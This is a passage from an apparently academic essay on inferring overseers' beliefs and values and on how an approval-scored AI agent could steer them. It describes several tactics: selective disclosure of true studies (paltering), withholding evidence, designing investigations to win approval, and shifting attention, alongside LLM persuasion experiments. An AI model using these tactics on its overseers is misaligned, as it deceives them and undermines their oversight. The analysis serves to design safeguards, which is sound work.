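Even if beliefs and values are distinct states of mind, as Humeans hold, the designers still have to find out what each shareholder believes and values, and they see only votes and approval. Suppose one shareholder, Nora, thinks the smoke does harm with probability 0.2 and would count that harm as a loss of 10 points. Another, Paul, puts the probability at 0.8 but would count the harm as a loss of only 2.5. Both expect a loss of 2 points, so both would vote for filters if they counted the price as a loss of 1 point, and against them if they counted it as a loss of 3. By varying the price, the designers can learn that the expected loss is 2 points, but not which probability and which size of loss produced it.

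The division between belief and value matters once the agent reports its evidence. If strong evidence makes both shareholders certain of the harm, Nora expects a loss of 10 and votes for filters costing 3, while Paul expects a loss of 2.5 and still votes against them.

The designers can also misread a change. Suppose Nora's expected loss rises from 2 to 8 after a report with photographs. Her belief may have risen to 0.8, in which case the agent deserves credit for all six points. Or her belief may have risen only to 0.4 while the photographs doubled the loss to 20, and then the agent deserves credit for two points.

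This difficulty is separate from the recanting witness, which leaves the score open even when the designers can observe every shareholder's belief and value.

### Bets and state-dependent utility

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer a bet. If Nora will pay up to £20 for a ticket that pays £100 when the smoke is harmful, her probability seems to be 0.2, and Paul should be willing to pay £80. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea. He treated each act as leading to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and proved that anyone whose choices among acts obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. His theorem also seems to fix the person's probabilities uniquely.

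It does so only on the further assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains. Savage's axioms exclude some violations of this assumption. For instance, nobody who obeys them prefers more money in one state and less in another. But they allow £100 to matter twice as much in one state as in another. Let p be the original probabilities, u the utility of an outcome, and f(s) the outcome of act f in state s. Then for any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

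$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The right-hand side changes the probability of each state and rescales the utilities there to compensate. Every act keeps its expected utility, so no choice among acts can show which side describes the person. Here is Nora described in both ways:

| | Probability | Loss from the harm | Felt cost of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
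| First description: smoke harmful | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
| First description: smoke harmless | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |
| Second description: smoke harmful | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Second description: smoke harmless | 0.2 | 0 | 12 |

In both descriptions the expected loss is 2 and the expected cost is 3. The second gives Nora the same belief and the same concern about the harm as Paul, but makes money matter 16 times as much to her if the smoke is harmless, so she still pays £20 for the ticket. The bet therefore distinguishes Nora from Paul only if the designers already know that, for each of them, money matters equally whether or not the smoke is harmless.

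It is unsafe to assume that money has the same utility for shareholders whether or not the smoke is harmful, because harmful smoke would bring lawsuits and leave them poorer. Baccelli gives an example with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the uncertain event, and company shares can serve as the second currency. Suppose a shareholder is indifferent between winning £100 if the smoke is harmful and winning £100 if it is harmless. From bets in cash, an observer would infer a probability of 1/2 that the smoke is harmful. But if a share is worth half as much when the smoke is harmful, the observer would infer 1/3 from bets that pay out in shares. The observer cannot tell from the shareholder's choices which unit, if either, has the same utility in both states.

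Many decision theorists have thought that choices can reveal beliefs only when people can influence which state of the world comes about. Baccelli shows that this can work if people can shift the probabilities in enough different ways without making themselves worse off, but shareholders can't change whether the smoke they have already emitted was harmful. He also shows that influence isn't always necessary. Someone who holds a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result in effect uses different probabilities for different options, so their choices can contain enough information to identify the range. This still requires an assumption about utility that can't be tested from choices, and the range may partly reflect caution rather than belief. For people who maximise expected utility and cannot influence the state, Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot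 reveal their beliefs.

### Why Jeffrey's theory leaves more room

Savage's method requires people to rank gambles that could never take place, such as one in which the toss of a coin determines tomorrow's weather. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids this. People rank only propositions, such as "the factory fits filters", and each proposition keeps the probability they actually give it. This is closer to what overseers do when they approve or disapprove of a plan, but it supplies less information. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out how much freedom remains. If U measures utility from a zero at the person's average expectation, these new probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences:

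$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + cU(A)), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{U(A)}{1 + cU(A)}$$

Here c is any number that keeps 1 + cU(A) positive for every proposition A. Suppose a shareholder finds four possibilities equally likely, filters cost 3 points, and harmful smoke without filters costs 10. Adding 4 to every utility makes the average zero. With c = −1/6, the two descriptions are:

| Possibility | P | U | P′ | U′ |
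|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, smoke harmful | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Filters, smoke harmless | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| No filters, smoke harmful | 0.25 | −6 | 0.50 | −3 |
| No filters, smoke harmless | 0.25 | 4 | 0.08 | 12 |

Fitting filters has a utility of 1 in the first description and 1.2 in the second, while not fitting them has utilities of −1 and −0.86 respectively. The shareholder prefers filters in both descriptions, and every other preference is the same too. But the probability that the smoke is harmful rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the benefit of filters if it is harmful falls from 7 points to 4.2.

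Oddly, the second description makes the smoke harmful with probability 0.5 if the factory fits filters and 0.86 if it doesn't, as though the decision were evidence about the smoke, whereas in the first the probability is the same either way. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows the same effect in an example about a traveller choosing between two paths. Designers who knew that the shareholder saw no such connection could reject the second description, but they would then be relying on knowledge of the shareholder's beliefs that did not come from preferences.

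Preferences fix the probabilities if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since then only c = 0 keeps the factor positive everywhere. A person with such a utility function has no best or worst prospect, but Broome finds it unclear what else must distinguish their preferences. In Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, the geometry allows only two cases. The preferences either fix the probabilities exactly or permit a family of transformations like the one in the table.

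### When people may also reason badly

Nora and Paul both act sensibly on what they believe and want, but real overseers forget things, misjudge evidence and fail to plan ahead. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows for any such failing. It describes a person by a reward function R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything else about the person's decisions, including false beliefs and biases. The paper also assumes that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

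Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function. So whatever an AI does to serve the person, under at least one of these reward functions its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

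- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails every time.

A programmer can build any of these explanations from a sensible one by computing the behaviour and adding a few lines, so none can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds little length. For example, a shareholder who wants her neighbours to be healthy and votes accordingly behaves exactly like one who wants them to be ill and always chooses the wrong means.

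Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language that can express the steps briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that the sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

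One of their examples shows how the result applies to beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his manner, that he has the winning cards. Her desires and beliefs in one explanation are the opposite of those in the other, but both explain why she calls.

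The same ambiguity affects the proposal's central judgement, whether an agent has changed someone's values. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour changes after an AI intervenes. One explanation is that the person now wants something else and pursues it rationally. Another is that they want what they wanted before, but the AI has made them act against it. Both explanations fit everything the person does before and after the intervention. If shareholders vote for filters after seeing the photographs, we can't tell from their votes whether the photographs changed their values or impaired their judgement.

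### Replies to the result

One objection is that the same argument would rule out simplicity as a guide in physics, since someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people draw that conclusion. A related objection is that the sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest. If people really do act from beliefs and goals, the most compact program for their behaviour might contain those beliefs and goals. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the sign-reversed explanation would be only slightly longer, and a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language. One could rule out the reversed explanation and the three absurd ones by hand, but others nearly as bad would remain, and excluding them all would require assuming the answer that the method was supposed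 to find.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI could be given the "normative assumptions" people use to judge each other's wishes and mistakes. People make such judgements all the time and often agree. Since observation alone cannot support these judgements, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. In the shareholders' case, one such assumption might be that people seldom want to harm strangers. But these judgements vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

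Designers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice's decision process estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when those chances were good, designers could infer that she wanted money, whereas if it estimated them from Bob's manner and called when they were bad, she probably wanted him to win. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

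### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose supplying the missing beliefs separately. They start from an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have counted the feedback as approval of grasping.

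Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". Each feature has a fixed value R to the evaluator. The true worth G of a course of behaviour ξ, and the feedback F that an evaluator gives after an observation o, are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad F(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here λ is the degree to which feature ω is actually present, and ε is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is. A belief model consists of the list of features, the functions λ and ε, and any known restrictions on R. The designers look for values R that would produce the feedback under this model, then use them to calculate G.

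Several sets of values may fit the evaluators' ratings. Suppose the features are clean air and secure jobs, and every report makes the evaluators believe that the two rise together. They rate a plan at 5 if they think it brings one unit of each, and at 10 if they think it brings two. The values of one unit of each must then add up to 5, but they could be 5 and 0, or 1 and 4. If the agent can in fact clean the air without securing any jobs, the designers don't know how much the evaluators would value that. If the evaluators also gave a 4 to a plan that they believed would bring one unit of clean air and no secure jobs, the designers could conclude that the values are 4 and 1.

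Feedback leaves values ambiguous if they could change in a way that alters the true worth of some possible behaviour but leaves all the feedback the same. Lang and Forré write this ambiguity as Λ(ker ℰ ∩ V), where ℰ maps values to feedback, ker ℰ contains the changes in values that do not affect feedback, V is the set of permitted values, and Λ maps values to true worth. They call a model complete if there is no such ambiguity. A model is complete if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that evaluators believe in after some observation. The evaluators' beliefs may be false, provided the designers know what they are.

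In Nora's case, the method divides the expected loss by her belief. An expected loss of 2 gives a value of 10 if the designers put her belief at 0.2, and 2.5 if they put it at 0.8. A wrong belief model therefore produces a wrong value, and the mistake may not be detectable from Nora's rating. Lang and Forré acknowledge that realistic designers could not specify beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is sufficient if it is complete and can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this in practice.

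The method also assumes that R stays the same whatever the evaluator sees. This is a limitation for the proposal, which is meant for agents that might change R, but designers who knew the evaluator's beliefs could test the assumption. If they knew that Nora's belief had risen from 0.2 to 0.4 while her expected loss rose from 2 to 8, no single value would fit both ratings, and they would have evidence that her values had changed as well as her beliefs.

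### Paying, informing and asking

Designers can get beliefs for such a model by paying for accurate reports. Suppose they ask Nora for a probability r that the smoke is harmful and later pay her £100 × (1 − (x − r)²), where x is 1 if it proves harmful and 0 if not. If she wants to maximise her expected payment, her best answer is her true probability, 0.2. But if money matters twice as much to her when the smoke is harmful, her best answer is 1/3. The method therefore works only if money is worth the same to her in both states, as Savage's bets also required. Someone must also eventually establish whether the smoke was harmful.

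Another approach is to change what people know while keeping the stakes the same. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice one would learn what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. The designers could give the shareholders a study whose result is four times as likely if the smoke is harmful as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, Nora's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and her expected loss from 2 to 5. Paul's belief rises from 0.8 to 0.94, but his expected loss rises only from 2 to 2.35. At a price of 3, Nora now votes for the filters and Paul does not.

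The inference holds only if both shareholders judge the study's strength correctly and the cost of filters matters equally in both states. The two descriptions of Nora in the betting example would still predict the same votes after the study or any other evidence. That ambiguity doesn't matter if the designers only want to predict how evidence will change her vote, but it does if they want to know what she believes.

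A more serious problem is that the method works only if the study doesn't change values. If Paul's expected loss also rose to 5, he might have been like Nora from the start, or the study might have made him care twice as much about the harm. The method therefore assumes the unlinked graph and cannot test it.

The remaining option is to ask people directly how likely they think the harm is, and how much they would mind it if they were certain of it. A comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* points out that Jeffrey's theory can yield unique probabilities if it takes judgements about which of two things is more likely as separate data. Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) does something similar for Savage's theory. People choose among ordinary acts and also rank lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as an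 even chance of "the smoke is harmful and you receive £100". If the two rankings agree within each state and both satisfy the standard axioms, they determine a unique probability for the states that matter to the person's choices. Some such additions do not make beliefs unique. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) examines an earlier system that has this problem because the analyst chooses an auxiliary probability arbitrarily.

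No lottery can make the smoke harmful, so shareholders can only say how they would rank these combinations. Their answers are useful if they understand the questions, know their own preferences and answer honestly. Honesty is hardest to assume when the answers will set the agent's score, because a shareholder who wants the filters can make them more likely by overstating either how likely the harm is or how much it matters.

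## Theory of selective disclosure: steering people with true statements only

Suppose the designers can measure what every shareholder believes and values, and they forbid the agent to say anything false. The agent still decides which facts to report and which to leave out. Economists have studied this choice, known as selective disclosure, since about 1980, mostly with salesmen, companies and lawyers in mind.

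### Ten studies, five on each side

Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether the factory's smoke harms the neighbours. Five support the claim that it does, and five count against it. Each study is 1.5 times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and 1.5 times as likely to count against the claim if it is false as if it is true.

By Bayes' rule, each supporting study multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 and each opposing study divides them by 1.5. A shareholder who starts at a probability of 0.5, or even odds, and reads all ten studies ends at 0.5. If the agent shows only the five supporting studies, describing each accurately, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88.

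This shareholder is naive in one respect, which is to treat the five studies as all the evidence there is. Readers who know more about the selection move less:

| What the shareholder thinks | Belief after seeing five supporting studies |
|---|---|
| These five studies are the only ones | 0.88 |
| There are ten, and the agent shows the best five | 0.69 |
| There are either five or ten, with equal probability, and the agent shows every supporting one | 0.57 |
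| There are ten, and the agent shows every supporting one | 0.50 |

A shareholder who knows that the agent shows every supporting study can infer that the other five of the ten count against the claim. If the agent instead always shows the best five, the shareholder learns only that at least five support it. That happens with probability 0.83 if the claim is true and 0.37 if it is false, so the shareholder's belief that the claim is true is 0.69.

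The difference can change how a shareholder votes. If W is 5, a naive shareholder values preventing the harm at 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 points and votes for filters that cost 3 points. After reading all ten studies, the same shareholder would value it at 2.5 points and vote against them. Only a derived preference has changed, so a path-specific objective would give the agent full credit for the vote. Using true statements to create a false impression like this is called paltering.

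### What silence can reveal

A wary audience can sometimes force an informed party to tell it everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them, or be vague and say that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard, but he may not misreport. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, and acts in her own interest on whatever he reports, he ends up revealing everything that matters to her purchase. Sanford Grossman gave essentially the same argument, which economists call the unravelling result.

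Suppose an inspector gives the factory a smoke reading from 1, the cleanest, to 5, and all five readings are equally likely. The agent wants the shareholders to think the smoke is as clean as possible, and it can either publish the reading or withhold it. If the shareholders took silence to mean an average reading of 3, an agent with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so an agent with a 3 would publish too. That leaves 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so an agent with a 4 would also publish. The shareholders can therefore infer from silence that the reading is 5.

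This changes an earlier example, in which an agent that planned to leave the chimneys alone gained approval by withholding its evidence of harm. The calculation assumed that the shareholders' belief stayed at 0.2 when they heard nothing. If they knew that the agent had investigated and would have published any reassuring result, its silence would alarm them as much as a report of the harm.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, several of them strong, and reviews evidence that the result often fails in practice. One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing the smoke reading cost the agent the equivalent of 0.7 of a point on the scale, an agent with a 4 would keep quiet, because publishing would improve the shareholders' estimate by only half a point. Agents with cleaner factories would still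 publish, but the shareholders could not tell a 4 from a 5.

The audience must also know that the silent party has something to report. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers know nothing about the quality of their goods, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose shareholders start with a 0.5 belief that the smoke is harmful, and there is an even chance that the agent has run a decisive test. The agent publishes a clean result but withholds one that shows harm. Because silence could mean either bad news or no test, it raises the shareholders' belief in harm only to 0.67. It would have raised it to 1 if they had known the agent had run the test.

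Unravelling also fails when people don't think about what is missing. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly assume their own hospital is above average when it publishes no ratings. An overseer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's reports in a day is unlikely to ask what the agent left out of each one.

An overseer also needs to know what the agent wants. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* includes this among the conditions under which a decision maker can rely on a single interested party. A buyer knows that a salesman wants to sell, so she can infer that anything he hides is bad news about the product. Shareholders who cannot tell whether their agent favours the filters don't know whether its silence is a sign of harm or safety.

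Even a perfectly sceptical audience may not have time to take in all the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. The shareholder who ends with a belief of 0.69 is in the same position as this buyer. That belief is correct on average over the cases in which the agent can find five supporting studies, but it is too high when exactly five of the ten support the claim and too low when all ten do, since the full evidence would then justify 0.98.

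### Choosing what to find out

An informed party that must report everything it learns can still choose what to learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must then report the full outcome to the judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both initially put that probability at 0.3.

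With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
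|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Her reasoning is sound, because each defendant she convicts has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, so a conviction is as likely to be right as an acquittal. But the investigation does not make her more accurate. She reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

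The prosecutor works under one constraint, which is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her belief before it. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if μ₀ is the prior belief and τ(μ) is the probability that the investigation leads to the posterior belief μ, then

$$\sum_{\mu} \tau(\mu)\,\mu = \mu_0$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can design an investigation to produce any spread of beliefs in the judge, as long as their average equals her prior belief. The prosecutor cannot make her more convinced of guilt on average, but can choose how her belief varies from case to case. Raising her probability of guilt to 0.5 in some cases wins convictions, and lowering it to 0 in others loses none, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

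Whether an agent can exploit this depends on how its score varies with belief. Suppose shareholders have a belief of 0.2 and a W of 5, and the agent scores a point if they vote for filters costing 3, which they do once their belief reaches 0.6. With a decisive test, they would vote for the filters with probability 0.2. With a test that always detects real harm but also reports harm one time in six when there is none, they would do so with probability 1/3.

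If the designers instead use the graded approval B × W − 3, approval rises linearly with belief. Its average is then −2 for every test, so the agent gains nothing by choosing how the test is designed. This is a reason to collect ratings from overseers rather than yes-or-no verdicts, although ratings protect only overseers who reason as well as the judge.

The protection also fails if values follow beliefs. Suppose W is 5 + 5B, so that shareholders who believe more in the harm also care more about it. A decisive test then raises average approval of the filters from −1.8 to −1, because shareholders who learn that the harm is real approve so strongly. An agent that wants filters will therefore investigate as much as it can. An agent that wants to leave the chimneys alone, and scores 3 − B × W, prefers not to investigate, because its average score would fall from 1.8 to 1. A path-specific score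 holds W at its baseline, which makes the score linear in B again, so the agent neither gains nor loses on average by investigating.

The theory assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide an unfavourable result, which Kamenica and Gentzkow think is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A rational judge will trust a sender less if it can conceal results, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with her would win more than 60 convictions. This limit does not apply to a naive reader, whose belief rises every time the agent shows another favourable study.

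In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to design a test in which one language model tries to persuade another of a claim from a collection of human debates. The second model, the receiver, rates its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Across 475 cases, the most persuasive of seven models, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The persuaders relied mostly on appeals to evidence, credibility and impact.

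Cheng and You see these results as broadly in line with the theory, but the receivers probably did not reason like the judge. If a receiver's stated position roughly tracks its belief, a perfect reasoner would not move towards the persuader on average, so a steady gain suggests that the receivers were naive. The receiver sees the message but not the rule by which the persuader chose it, and the training reward counts only the receiver's change of position, so it doesn't favour true messages over false ones. The results also depended heavily on the receiver, since DeepSeek-R1 moved a different one by 1.48 points with a single message. Forty-five people who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged the changes of position reasonable in direction and size, but experiments on truthful persuasion would need to test whether people would change their own minds in the same way.

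### Facts that change what people attend to

In all these cases, the agent works through beliefs, and the shareholders vote according to values they already had. But a true statement can also change which features of an option a person is thinking about. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, base a theory of preference on this. Options have properties, such as being sweet or being healthy, and only some of these motivate a person at any given time. Dietrich and List call that set of properties the person's motivational state, M. The person also has a "weighing relation", written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. In state M, the person likes x at least as much as y exactly when the motivating properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

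$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks health above sweetness. This person picks a healthy cake that isn't sweet over a sweet one that isn't healthy when both properties motivate them, but picks the sweet one when they are thinking only of sweetness. Properties can also crowd each other out. Richard Titmuss suggested in 1970, after comparing paid and unpaid blood donors, that people who focus on being paid for something may lose sight of the good it does for others.

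Suppose the shareholders already know that filters would protect the neighbours and reduce the dividend, and that they would put the neighbours first if they had both in mind. An agent that wants to leave the chimneys alone could send them a month of accurate reports about dividends and never mention the neighbours. The shareholders learn nothing about the smoke and B does not move, yet they vote against the filters. The rule that beliefs must average to the prior does not protect them here, because no belief has changed.

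It is disputable whether such a shift is a change of value. Standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List (2011) describe it in *A model of non-informational preference change*, attributes every change of preference between options to new information. Dietrich and List doubt that shifts of attention can generally be fitted into that theory by describing the options in more detail and saying that the person has learned which detailed outcome to expect. Someone whose preferences changed only through learning by Bayes' rule could not respond to a possibility they had never considered, and would not keep switching between two preferences as their surroundings changed. They also would not stay out of a bar for fear that seeing wine would reverse their wish not to drink, as a person fighting an addiction might.

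Dietrich and List find another reading more promising. The weighing relation could itself be the person's fundamental preference, which ranks options as the person perceives them. A shift of attention then changes the perception but not the fundamental preference. They consider the choice between this reading and their original one partly a matter of taste, and suggest that psychology may be needed to settle it.

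The designers have to decide what W stands for without waiting for psychologists to settle the question. If W is the weighing relation, the dividend reports leave it unchanged and the agent gets full credit for the votes they win. If W is the weight that a shareholder gives the neighbours when voting, the agent doesn't get that credit under the path-specific score. An agent that reminds shareholders of neighbours they had forgotten, as a good adviser would, is also denied credit.

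The momentary weight seems the safer choice. The case for letting an agent influence its overseers rests on what they can learn from it, and an agent that wins approval by directing their attention has told them nothing. Designers who want reminders could require them as a separate rule. A shift of attention still differs from a lasting change in what someone cares about, and the model suggests a test to tell them apart, which is to present the dividend and the neighbours to the shareholders together. If the shareholders go back to supporting the filters, only their attention had shifted. Otherwise, the weighing relation itself may have changed, which the model does not allow for. The test assumes that mentioning a consideration is enough to make it motivate people, which may not hold for shareholders who have heard about dividends for a month.

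### What stricter rules would achieve

Designers could add to the ban on false statements in several ways:

| Rule | What the agent can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report every relevant fact it has | Hide the five opposing studies | Choose which tests to run and which facts to stress |
| Explain how it selected its facts | Mislead readers who correct for the selection | Mislead readers who don't, and choose which tests to run |
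| Face a second informant with opposite aims | Hide facts the other side has, or stop at a test that suits it | Keep quiet about anything that neither informant wants known |

Full disclosure brings the naive shareholder's belief back from 0.88 to 0.5, if the shareholder has time to read all ten studies. It doesn't stop the prosecutor, who reported everything and still won twice as many convictions as there were guilty defendants. Full disclosure may also discourage investigation. Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish every finding. A rule that covers only one kind of fact can also shift effort away from others. For example, a company required to publish its smoke readings might clean up its smoke and neglect its waste water.

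Explaining the selection takes less of the reader's time. If the agent says it has shown all the supporting studies and that there were ten studies in total, a shareholder can get back to 0.5 without opening the other five. But someone has to check that the explanation is true, and the shareholder has to take it into account. Dranove and Jin cite work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers disclosed a conflict of interest and people still discounted the biased advice less than they should have. Disclosure may also have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. Requiring an explanation of the selection doesn't restrain the prosecutor either, because the judge already knows how the investigation works.

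A second informant can help even readers who take everything at face value. If someone who opposes the filters shows the shareholders the other five studies, their estimate returns to 0.5 without their having to think about selection. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between informants is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated decision maker, but it can be when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition Milgrom and Roberts identified is that, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known.

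Opposition also works against the prosecutor. While the judge is uncertain, either the prosecution or the defence is about to lose the case and can only gain by ordering another test. If both can keep ordering tests, they stop only when the judge knows the truth. However, two AI agents that depend on the same shareholders' approval may not be opponents in this sense, since each may prefer the shareholders to hear that the factory is safe. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding informants can even leave the audience worse off, because each may reveal less when others are revealing something.

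None of these rules controls emphasis directly. An agent can report all ten studies and still devote its first page to dividends. An opponent could draw attention back to the neighbours, but it would have its own reasons to choose the most moving photographs. The rules also cannot prevent the facts themselves from changing what shareholders value, as they do in the linked graph.

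## Experiments that gave people facts and measured their attitudes

The closest experimental tests of whether learning a fact changes what people want come from research on public opinion. Researchers choose a fact that many people get wrong, tell it to a random part of their sample, and then ask everyone what they believe and what they want. Hearing the fact usually changes people's beliefs but only sometimes changes their attitudes, such as support for a policy or approval of a politician. The effect on attitudes depends heavily on which fact the researchers choose.

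### How many immigrants there are

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and those who guess highest tend to have the least favourable views of immigration. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Hopkins, Sides and Citrin gave people accurate information in seven survey experiments over 11 years to test whether the overestimates cause those views. The information lowered people's estimates but had little effect on their attitudes. Sides reports on the website Good Authority that in one experiment, estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 among those whose own guess the survey explicitly corrected.

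A working paper with the same title, by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), gives detailed results from four national surveys of non-Hispanic Americans. A typical version asked participants whether they had heard a news story that about 12 in every 100 people in the United States were immigrants. Participants then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). The table compares these participants with people who only guessed the figure.

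| Survey | Treatment | Change in support for restriction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Guess, then correct figure | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | Correct figure only | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | Correct figure only | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov | Correct figure only | +0.04 | 0.10 |

Anyone who had run only one of the first three surveys would probably have reported an effect, and the 2008 effect would have contradicted the other two. Hopkins and colleagues first suspected that correcting people's guesses provoked a backlash, while simply informing them did not, but the 2010 surveys did not support this. People with the largest misperceptions did not respond differently from the rest. In an experiment with 310 participants, telling people the immigrant share in their own ZIP code did not change their attitudes either. Nor did telling others that about 3 per cent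 of residents were in the country illegally, when the average guess was 21 per cent.

These results are more surprising than they look, because respondents said whether they wanted more or fewer immigrants than there are now. Someone who wants immigrants to make up 20 per cent of the population, and thinks they make up 28 per cent, should want fewer. After learning that the figure is 12 per cent, the same person should want more, without any change of values. Apparently few people have a preferred percentage in mind.

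### Who the immigrants are and how they get in

In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave people a broader set of facts. Participants estimated five statistics: the share of immigrants in the population, the share who are undocumented, and the shares of immigrants who are unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. A random half then saw the correct answers beside their own. The first sample had 1,193 Americans and the second had 802, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Four weeks later, 88 per cent of the second sample answered the questions again.

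The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers varied among people who did not see the statistics. Positive numbers mean views more favourable to immigrants.

| Outcome | First sample | Second sample | Second sample after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the topics of the five statistics | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| General beliefs about immigrants' effect on the country | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
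| Policy preferences | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The effects are smaller for questions less directly related to the statistics. Neither immediate effect on policy preferences is distinguishable from zero. The effect measured later is distinguishable from zero, but it does not differ significantly from the immediate effect in the same sample. People who saw the statistics were no more likely to sign a petition for more green cards (permits for permanent residence). In the second sample, they offered 42 cents more of a possible ten dollars to a charity that supports immigrants, but the first sample showed no clear effect on donations.

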